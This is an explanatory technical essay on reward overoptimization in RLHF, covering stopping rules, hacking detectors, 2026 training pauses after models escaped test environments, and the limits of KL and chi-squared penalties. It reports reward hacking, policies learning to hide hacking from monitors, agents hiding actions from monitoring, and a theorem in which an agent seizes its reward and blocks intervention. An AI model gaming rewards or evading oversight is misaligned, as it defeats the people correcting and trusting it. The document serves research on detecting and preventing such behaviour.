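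The underlying theorem compares any two policies, so a developer could still use it to check one update at a time, with a new limit for θ each time. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expensive expert judgement, which would again require paying for new gold labels. They also suggest collecting more information about the true reward when the rule triggers a stop, which would let training resume, but they leave this mostly to future work. For language models, occupancy measures over all possible texts are also far too large to compute, and estimates from samples would be noisy.

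### Stopping on a warning sign

A developer who can't set a last step in advance can watch for signs of trouble, the most direct of which is a falling score on a held-out evaluation. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated a rule that ends a training run after two consecutive falls and keeps its best checkpoint. In the main experiment, 60% of the simulated RLHF runs peaked and then declined, while the rest kept improving. The rule caught 99% of the declining runs and stopped only 1.5% of the improving ones. Stopping every run at a fixed share of its planned length caught all the declining runs but also stopped 64.5% of the improving ones. Watching for a plateau in the training loss missed more than half of the declining runs.

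The curves are synthetic, and Zhang and colleagues say the main missing step is testing the rule on real training records. When they made the evaluations much noisier, the rule caught only 70% of the declining runs.

The simulation also assumes that each run has an end, with an evaluation after every 15% of its progress. Without an end, the number of checks is unlimited and false alarms accumulate. When a healthy policy has stopped improving, its measured score varies only by chance. If the measurement errors are independent, the score will fall twice in a row after about eight checks on average, whatever the size of the errors. At one check every five hours, that's less than two days. A developer can require more or larger falls before stopping, but this delays the response to a real decline. New kinds of request can also lower the score without any hacking.

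Other signals don't need a gold reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes *evaluator stress tests*, which make controlled changes to the policy's outputs during training to probe the evaluator. It also describes the Cluster Separation Index, which is used to find responses whose internal representations lie far outside the usual range. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) tested a set of automated detectors in 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. The detectors found about 82% of the hacking, and roughly one alarm in five was false, but these environments are much simpler than conversations with users.

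Wang and colleagues compared several detectors on the six runs in which their language model had learned to hack. The detectors were given the prompts, responses and rubrics, and most were also given the overall scores, but none had the clean score. Monitors that read the model's reasoning one step at a time missed the hacking in three runs, and access to the overall score didn't help. An AI agent that could search the logs and run its own calculations found the hacking in all six. It dated the onset to within 16 steps of the reference onset in five runs and was 82 steps late in the sixth, where the model adopted the rewarded format slowly.

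The agent's accuracy is weak evidence of how early it would have raised an alarm. It compared early checkpoints with late ones and then narrowed down when the change began, so it had evidence that wouldn't have existed at the onset. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms either. An investigator like this seems most useful for deciding how far back to roll a model once someone suspects a problem.

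A warning sign also must not be part of the reward. Deng and colleagues point to earlier evidence that a policy trained against a monitor can learn to hide its hacking. Using the monitor only to stop training puts less pressure on the policy to evade it, although repeated stops and rollbacks still favour policies whose hacking the monitor misses.

### Pausing instead of stopping

Even someone who accepts all these difficulties can reply that people don't need to know the last step, because they can pause any run when something looks wrong, fix the problem and continue. OpenAI and Anthropic both did something like this in 2026, but while developing new models, not with a product that learns continually from its users.

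In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately paused work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical cyber capabilities, and paused parts of the work on it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a frontier laboratory slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

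OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's reasons were the hack, which had already harmed outsiders, and evidence about what Astra might be able to do.

In September, OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Reinforcement learning resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, so the pause apparently came before serious damage, though it followed an actual escape.

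Anthropic's case is closer to overoptimization. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Deng and colleagues cite the same post as reporting that reward hacks and loopholes had begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them. If that backlog prompted the pause, the reward hacking itself was the warning sign, but it prompted action only after models had found more hacks than people could fix.

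These pauses show that large laboratories can interrupt reinforcement learning for days or weeks despite the commercial cost. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. The pauses are weaker evidence that laboratories pause early enough. An intrusion at least partly prompted both of OpenAI's pauses in reinforcement learning, and the company didn't cite a fall in gold reward as a reason for either.

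OpenAI has since tried to shorten the delay. Its monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. This approach suits an event such as unauthorized access, which someone can recognize from a single log. A gradual decline in the quality of advice may involve no such event, and it could take weeks of outcomes to notice.

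The work done during a pause also matters. OpenAI used its September pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, then fixed the weaknesses they found and restricted internet access. On 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several further vulnerabilities from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

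Pausing an open-ended run could be less disruptive in one respect, because the product can keep serving users with frozen weights. But those weights may already be the problem, so the developer may also have to restore an older checkpoint and lose what the model has learned since. If the reward is faulty, training will run into the same errors when it resumes, unless the developer has corrected the reward or limited how far the policy can move.

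## What a KL penalty to a fixed reference policy limits

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move while training continues. If the reference policy, the coefficient β and the reward are all fixed, this limit holds however long the run lasts, even though enough small steps could otherwise carry the policy any distance.

### The policy that training approaches

For a single prompt, define a new policy by reweighting the reference policy:

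$$\pi^{*}(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the penalized objective makes the terms with π_ref cancel:

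$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$$

Z is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So π* is the unique best policy, and any update that raises the objective reduces the policy's KL divergence from π*.

This formula does not depend on the number of training steps, so a run of a billion steps has the same target as a run of a thousand. The penalty also limits how far the target can be from the reference policy. The reference policy has no penalty and π* maximizes reward minus penalty, so the reward π* gains over the reference must be at least as large as its penalty. Its divergence is therefore at most that gain divided by β. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02, the limit is 50 nats. If live feedback changes the reward, the target moves, but the same limit applies to each new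 target.

Fifty nats is a large divergence, and a small β permits quite extreme policies. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a response whose reward is 0.1 higher than another's is expected to win only 52% of comparisons, yet its odds relative to the other are multiplied by e⁵, about 148. Two responses that the reference policy gives equally often would end up at 99.3% and 0.7%. A short run may end long before it reaches such a policy, in which case the step limit constrains the policy more than the penalty does. Without a step limit, the choice of β matters much more.

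Actual training only approximates this optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as one approximate optimizer for the objective, and an unstable run can overshoot the optimum. The book also notes that a response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability under any policy with a finite penalty. Language models give almost every sequence of tokens some probability, so in practice the penalty discourages unusual responses without ruling them out.

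### A ceiling on learning

The same formula shows what the limit costs. Whatever the reward and whatever β, the objective can't exceed β ln Z. Suppose the gold reward R of the reference policy's responses follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and use R − μ as the reward. For a normal distribution, Z is exactly exp(σ²/2β²), so any policy within K nats of the reference satisfies

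$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\mu\;\le\;\beta K+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

Here β can be any positive number and needn't be the coefficient used in training. The right side is smallest when β = σ/√(2K). Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\mu\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

Aouad and colleagues prove their ceiling with this argument. The ceiling is a gain of 2σ at 2 nats, 4σ at 8 nats and 10σ at 50 nats. Doubling the maximum gain therefore takes four times the divergence, and unlimited improvement would require unlimited divergence. The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the proxy, so a developer who could optimize the gold reward directly would face the same ceiling.

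This limitation matters most for a system that is supposed to keep learning. Suppose a company fixes the reference policy for its support assistant and later launches a product. If the reference policy almost never gives the correct answers about that product, the KL penalty lowers the reward for them just as it does for an exploit.

Loosening the penalty helps only up to a point, because the developer also needs information about the gold reward. Aouad and colleagues prove a further ceiling of σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever ceiling is lower applies. If p is 1%, for example, 300,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 8.7 nats. Live feedback can supply new comparisons indefinitely, but in this model each tenfold increase supports only about 2.3 more nats.

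### KL penalties and early stopping

Gao and colleagues tried several penalty strengths with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, runs with a penalty had the same gold reward as runs without one. The penalty only made the gold reward level off earlier, so they compare it to early stopping. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters and say they had seen some evidence of this.

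A KL penalty may not be equivalent to early stopping. At the same divergence, the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalized runs, so the two must have produced different policies that happened to have equal gold reward. The penalized runs also needed more steps to reach the same divergence, and may have exploited the proxy during the extra steps. If the proxy were nearly perfect, a higher proxy reward would mean a higher gold reward, so the penalty should improve gold reward at a given divergence. PPO complicates the comparison because it already discourages large moves away from a recent policy. Gao and colleagues don't know why this seems to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

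Later evidence also suggests that a KL penalty can help even when runs are stopped early. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to follow instructions and stopped every run early according to its win rate in training. With a tuned KL penalty, the 3-billion-parameter model beat the reference answers 52.8% of the time, against 44.2% without a penalty. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the win rates were 27.6% and 21.7%. Runs with and without the penalty were stopped by the same method, so early stopping can't explain the gap, though a better stopping signal might have narrowed it.

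In an open-ended run, a penalized policy can stay near a chosen distance from the reference and keep learning from new requests, whereas early stopping freezes it. The developer still has to choose β so that the policy settles before the gold reward peaks. If β is too small, the penalty can hold the policy past the peak indefinitely. For example, if the peak is at 20 nats and the policy settles at 80, Gao and colleagues' law predicts that it will have 61% of the peak gain.

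### When developers leave the penalty out

Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026. Developers more often drop it when a rule computes the reward, for example by checking the answer to a math problem. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models did so, while the Kimi team kept it to make training more stable.

Their own experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show why the kind of reward matters. One condition used a rule to check the final answer, and the other used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to score the response from 1 to 5 against the true answer. Both also rewarded the required format.

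| Reward for correctness | Policy size | Accuracy before training | Trained without a penalty | Trained with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Model as judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Model as judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and made little difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger model's accuracy fell to almost nothing without a penalty. Ackermann and colleagues saw policies fool the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags. Their alternative, gradient regularization, beat the KL penalty in all four rows. It steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when their weights change slightly, on the theory that exploits tend to be narrow peaks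 in the proxy reward. They acknowledge that it could also favour a broad but wrong peak.

A rule can also be wrong, as in the programming tasks where models earned full reward by writing their own tests. A penalty limits the harm from such a rule but doesn't correct it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" and recommends correcting the reward itself.

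### What a small divergence permits

A policy can stay close to the reference on average and still change its rare behaviour greatly. Suppose the reference policy gives some kind of response with probability p. Multiplying the probability of every such response by 1/p makes that kind of response certain with the smallest possible KL divergence from the reference. Every probability ratio is then 1/p, so the divergence is ln(1/p) nats. For behaviour that occurs once in a million responses, that is 13.8 nats.

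Making it merely common is far cheaper. Raising the probability from p to q costs

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

If the reference policy shows a behaviour one time in a million, a trained policy could show it one time in a hundred, or 10,000 times as often, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08 nats. Gao and colleagues likewise point out that extremely small, well-targeted changes could substantially alter behaviour while keeping the KL divergence small, which is a greater concern for capable agents in unfamiliar situations.

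Whether training favours such a change depends on how much reward the rare behaviour earns. Doing it in 1% of responses adds 0.01 to the average reward if it earns one extra unit, but 10,000 for the same KL penalty if it can earn a million.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso treat the proxy reward U as the sum of the true utility V and an error X. How a KL limit affects each part depends on the tails of the distributions. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Normal distributions are light-tailed, while power laws are heavy-tailed.

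Consider a Pareto distribution, a power law in which the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² for any t above 1. Under the reference policy, the average reward is 2, and a reward above one million has a probability of 10⁻¹². Suppose a policy gives such outcomes a total probability of 0.001 and scales everything else down slightly. The divergence is

$$0.001\,\ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}}+0.999\,\ln\frac{0.999}{1-10^{-12}}\approx 0.0207-0.0010\approx 0.02\text{ nats}$$

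One response in 1,000 now has a proxy reward above a million, which adds at least 1,000 to the average proxy reward. The actual increase is about 2,000, because outcomes above a million average two million in this distribution. The same KL divergence, 0.02 nats, could raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most 0.2 standard deviations. If the extreme rewards come from error, the policy's average true utility hardly changes, because the policy behaves as before in the other 999 responses.

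A stronger penalty doesn't solve this. β would have to be around 100,000 to remove the incentive, and a policy could then aim for rewards above a billion instead. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, there are policies whose average reward is above any chosen number and whose divergence is below any chosen positive number. Their proof gives outcomes above t a total probability of c/t, for some constant c. As t grows, the average reward rises by at least c, while the divergence shrinks to zero because the tail falls so slowly.

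The reweighted optimum doesn't exist here either. Z is infinite for every β, so there is no best policy for training to approach, and the limit on a penalized run's distance no longer applies. (A model can produce only finitely many texts of a given length, so no reward on them is heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if its values grow large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well.)

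If the reward is light-tailed, limiting the KL divergence from the reference policy also limits the average reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. Kwa and colleagues prove that optimization can raise true utility V without limit if V has no upper bound and if V and the reward error X are independent and both light-tailed.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that error is independent of true utility. Suppose true utility V has a standard normal distribution. The proxy scores responses without error when V is below −1 or above 1, but its errors on the mediocre responses in between are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. Utility and error both have light tails, and the errors average zero at every level of true utility. Yet nearly all responses with extremely high proxy reward will be mediocre ones with large errors, because errors of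 that size are much more common than equally extreme true utility. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence between error and utility explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall.

### How likely this is in practice

These theorems show that harmful policies exist within a small KL budget, but they don't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that, with an ordinary penalty, the proxy reward and the divergence would more likely both grow, which could still allow real improvement. They are more pessimistic about capping the KL divergence or continually adjusting the penalty coefficient to hit a target. With either method, once the proxy reward is large, the policy may gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary responses.

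The length of the run also matters. Training can only reinforce outcomes it has sampled, so although the penalty stays in force, a longer run has more chances to find the outcomes that make it ineffective. With the Pareto reward above, the largest of n samples is typically about √n. A run the size of InstructGPT's, with 256,000 scored answers, would probably produce no reward much above 500, far short of a million. A product that collected a million rewards a day would get values near 20,000 within a year.

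Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and add only about 0.02 to the average reward.

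This result is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. The errors probably also depended on utility. Kwa and colleagues conclude that KL regularization alone can't explain why RLHF has worked with imperfect rewards.

Rewards from live outcomes may be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares and earns its profit as reward, since financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed. Revenue might be too if a few customers spend far more than the rest, but that would need measuring for each product. A click or a thumbs-up has a fixed maximum value, so it can't be heavy-tailed.

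Heavy-tailed revenue doesn't necessarily mean heavy-tailed error. If a company wants revenue and one customer really places an enormous order, the proxy and the true utility rise together. The problem arises when extreme values have another cause, such as a billing mistake that records a million-dollar sale or a customer who later demands a refund. A developer can cap the reward to remove the tail, as researchers do when they clip score changes in Atari games to between −1 and 1. But a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

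### Penalties that charge more for rare behaviour

Because KL divergence uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, a ratio of a billion counts as only about 21. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1\right]$$

The policy in the Pareto example has a KL divergence of 0.02 but a chi-squared divergence of about a million. If a reward has a finite standard deviation s under the reference policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain to s√χ², whatever the shape of the tail. This bound does not apply to the Pareto example, which has infinite variance, but it would apply with a slightly lighter tail, such as 1/t³.

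Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study Rényi divergences, a wider family that approaches KL divergence at order 1 and equals ln(1 + χ²) at order 2. Their guarantees cover tails that fall at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants, for some positive θ, which includes many heavy tails but excludes power laws. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with token sequences designed to attack the reward, higher-order penalties kept proxy and gold reward better aligned than KL did.

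Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the chi-squared divergence to guarantee something about the true reward. They assume that proxy and true reward have a correlation ρ on the behaviour of the reference policy, and make no assumption about how they compare elsewhere. If each gain is measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, then

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

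With a correlation of 0.8, a chi-squared divergence of 4 and a proxy gain of 1.8, the true gain is at least 0.75. If the proxy gain is 1 instead, the lower bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement. A developer can estimate the correlation using gold labels on only the reference policy's behaviour, but in a live system the correlation can change as users change.

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the divergence to occupancy measures, so their penalty covers the states a policy reaches as well as its actions. The penalty used in RLHF compares only actions. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, but they can differ greatly over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy because the proxy put too much weight on cost. Each action was close to the reference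 policy's, but patients' glucose eventually went far outside the healthy range, into states unlike those the reference policy reached.

In that simulation, the reference policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands), and training without a penalty lowered it to −599. Training with a KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, no better than the reference, while a chi-squared penalty on occupancy gave −47.6. Training on the true reward itself gave −43.4. The choice of divergence mattered much less in their RLHF experiment, where chi-squared reached 16.94 and KL 16.81, from a starting point of 16.37. The penalized results use the best coefficient for each penalty, and choosing it requires access to the true reward.

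Switching to occupancy measures and switching to chi-squared solve different problems. Kwa and colleagues note that a KL limit on occupancy has the same weakness against heavy tails as one on actions. Occupancy penalties are also harder to use, because nobody can calculate the divergence exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it by training another network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. In a product whose users keep changing, this would probably mean serving some of them with the old reference policy to get fresh samples.

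*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) argues that this method still optimizes one fixed proxy and gives only a weak worst-case guarantee. The paper instead trains policies against the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In the numerical example above, its tighter bound guarantees a true gain of about 0.92 instead of 0.75. The resulting policies also had better worst-case returns across five environments, as expected from optimizing for that case. Both guarantees hold only if the policy avoids every state-action pair that the reference policy never visits, because the correlation gives no information about those pairs.

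A chi-squared penalty also caps learning, because the limit of s√χ² applies to gold reward as much as to error. Making a one-in-a-million response certain requires a KL divergence of 13.8 nats but a chi-squared divergence of almost a million, whether the response is an exploit or a useful discovery. To improve further once the cap is reached, a developer has to loosen the limit or change the reference policy.

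## Why a KL limit may not hold a highly capable policy

A KL limit keeps the policy close to the reference policy, so its protection is only as good as the reference policy's behavior. Developers usually train the reference to imitate people, first on text from the internet and then, as with InstructGPT, on example responses. They may trust those people never to do certain things. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a model imitating those people can't be trusted in the same way, and that a sufficiently capable policy could exploit the difference between the model and the people while staying within a fairly tight KL limit.

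### The person and the imitator

Suppose a bank clerk never sends money without first phoning the customer. The clerk's records can't prove this, so a model trained on them gives an unconfirmed payment a probability of 1%. The KL divergence of the clerk from the model is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so the model is an excellent imitator by the usual measure. A policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the clerk, because the policy sometimes does what the clerk never does. If the reward favours unconfirmed payments, the policy can make them half the time and be only 1.6 nats from the model.

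Cohen and colleagues' Proposition 1 puts this generally. Let τ be the trusted person's policy, β the imitator and π the policy in training. (This β isn't the penalty coefficient.) For any positive number ε, however small, it is possible that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\beta)\le\varepsilon,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)\le\varepsilon,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)=\infty$$

Two policies can both be close to a third in KL divergence without being close to each other, unlike points under an ordinary distance. This is partly because KL divergence depends on whose behaviour one averages over. Imitation training averages over what the person being imitated does, so it strongly penalizes a model for giving those actions too little probability but hardly penalizes it for giving a little probability to things the person never does. Reinforcement learning can then raise those small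 probabilities.

### After an unprecedented event

More payment records could improve the bank model, but Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns situations with no records. The theorem assumes a single sequence of actions and observations that never restarts, in which trusted people chose the early actions.

The imitator in the theorem is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction. It assigns a starting weight of 2^−ℓ to every ℓ-bit computer program that might be generating the actions, then shifts weight towards the programs that predict the record well. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. No computer can compute it exactly, but it serves as a standard for careful, open-minded prediction.

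For every program that predicts the trusted people's actions, there is a longer program that makes identical predictions until an event that has never happened before, and then predicts whatever actions would earn very high reward. One of Cohen and colleagues' examples of such an event is that the next action will probably send an email to the White House. Both programs predict the record equally well, so no amount of past data can distinguish between them.

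The longer program has a lower weight only because of its length. If it needs Δ extra bits, it keeps at least 2^−Δ of the shorter program's weight. This holds for every program in the average, so once the event happens, the imitator gives at least a 2^−Δ share of its prediction to reward-maximizing behaviour. The imitator has made no mistake here, since it has no evidence of what the people would do next. A policy π that switches to this behaviour pays the usual log(1/p) cost:

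$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\;\le\;\Delta\ln 2,\qquad \Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)+d$$

Here ξ is the imitator, and K gives the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. The policy needs to compute the reward U and recognize the event E. It also needs one number, the target reward v multiplied by the probability ξ(h) that the imitator gave to the history so far. Cohen and colleagues admit that this term is harder to interpret, though v can be adjusted to make the product simpler. The constant d covers the code that searches for a policy earning more than v. (The paper divides by ln 2 where this formula multiplies, which gives a looser bound.)

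If Δ were 20 bits, the switch would add at most 13.9 nats to the KL divergence. Code for a search probably takes hundreds of bits or more, and at 1,000 bits the bound is 693 nats, far above the KL limits in most experiments. But the switch adds to the divergence only once, however long the policy goes on maximizing reward. The bound also doesn't depend on whether the trusted people would ever act that way.

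A high reward is dangerous only if the reward is flawed. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could earn near-maximal reward permanently only by taking control of its reward and preventing people from intervening. If the agent could earn near-maximal reward by doing its job well, the same theorem would describe a desirable outcome.

More imitation data helps a little, because it leaves fewer simple events unprecedented and so raises K(E). But by Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even one as slow as log log t. The proof relies on the fact that reaching step T is always a new event, and that some enormous numbers, such as 10^100, have very short descriptions. A simple new event therefore always lies ahead, though it may be so far ahead that a deployment with an end date never reaches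 it. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Replacing KL with another measure can make matters worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a cap on total variation distance, which limits how much probability a policy may move, the only actions that become more likely are reward-maximizing ones, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted person. A finite KL divergence at least rules out actions to which the reference gives zero probability. They didn't analyse the chi-squared divergence. Its penalty for the switch could be roughly 2^Δ, but it would penalize a useful new behaviour just as much if the imitator gave it the same low probability.

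### Budgets per step and budgets for life

The theorem counts KL divergence over the agent's whole life. That total is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, so if a developer allows an average of c nats per step, then after T steps

$$D_{1:T}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\xi(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\Big]\;\le\;cT$$

where h_t is the history before step t. The right side grows without limit. An agent that takes 100,000 actions a day with an allowance of 0.01 nats per action gains 1,000 nats of budget daily, more than enough for a 1,000-bit switch. Cohen and colleagues point out that a policy can imitate the reference at no cost, wait for an unprecedented event and spend the saved budget then. A run with no planned end supplies both the growing budget and the new events.

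A hard cap on the KL divergence at each step would prevent the policy from saving up its KL budget, but may only delay the switch. Suppose that after some event the imitator gives the first action of the switch a probability of one in a million at each step. The policy can raise this to one in a hundred with a KL divergence of only about 0.08 nats per step. If the opportunity persists, the policy will take that action after about 100 steps on average, and the imitator may then assign fairly high probability to the actions that follow.

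A KL penalty has a similar problem because the policy incurs the penalty for the switch only once, while the extra reward keeps accumulating. With a penalty coefficient of 0.02, a switch of 693 nats subtracts about 14 units of reward. If the switch gains only 0.001 units per step, the total gain exceeds the penalty after about 14,000 steps. It might never do so if the objective heavily discounts later rewards or covers only short episodes.

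The developer could instead set one KL budget for the agent's whole lifetime. But 20 nats spread over a million actions allows an average of only 0.00002 nats per action, and this average keeps shrinking as the run continues. Any change that adds even slightly to the KL divergence at every step, such as a new tone of voice, eventually uses up the budget, and the policy must then match the reference exactly. For an agent that is supposed to keep learning, a fixed lifetime budget therefore has nearly the same effect as early stopping.

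Most chatbots start each conversation afresh, and the usual training objective averages the KL penalty over prompts, so the policy can't carry unused KL budget from one conversation to another. It can still concentrate its divergence on rare prompts. A divergence of 693 nats on one prompt in 1,000 adds only about 0.7 nats to the average.

### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in an actual language model, the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which learned only to predict text. The policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the reference policy. After each student reply, a small sentiment model scored how positive it was, from 0 to 1, and the policy received that score as its reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

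They first tried the ordinary per-token KL penalty but couldn't tune it. Either the policy found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty stopped mattering, or the penalty was so strong that the policy learned nothing. So they designed a policy that could not exceed a KL budget for the whole episode, and gradually raised that budget during training to a final 10 or 20 nats.

An empty student reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and shorter exchanges leave room for more rewards. With a KL limit of 20 nats, the policy learned to have the teacher say nothing, and the student gave empty replies. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. A limit of 10 nats was too small for it to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it used nearly all 10 nats trying. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty replies. Further silence added little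 because Mixtral tends to continue a pattern once it is in the transcript.

GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts, and usually preferred the one from the less optimized teacher:

| Pair of teachers | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and the 10-nat policy | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral and the 20-nat policy | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
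| The 10-nat and 20-nat policies | 10-nat policy, 82.3% | 10-nat policy, 85.7% |

Making a policy always do something that people do in one conversation out of 22,000 takes a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the 10-nat policy, though within 10 nats of Mixtral, was probably more than 10 nats from the people behind Mixtral's training data. Proposition 1 allows this gap. Their inference remains a guess, because they didn't count such conversations and the 10-nat policy was silent only part of the time.

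Cohen and colleagues also doubled the episodes to 512 tokens, kept the total KL budgets the same and trained the policies further. Although this halved the divergence per token, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with the 10-nat budget and rose with the 20-nat budget, because more of the episode came after the switch. They advise developers to think about total KL divergence instead of divergence per token.

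### From the ideal imitator to real ones

The experiment supports the part of the theory that says an imitator can give a simple, unhuman behaviour enough probability for reinforcement learning to amplify it with only a small KL penalty. It didn't test the claim that reward-maximizing policies are simple *because* "find whatever earns the most reward" is a short instruction, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to that instruction. The experiment was also small. It used one language model and one reward, and the harm was a teacher who would probably seem condescending. Cohen and colleagues trained only seven policies and discarded one because it earned much less reward than the others.

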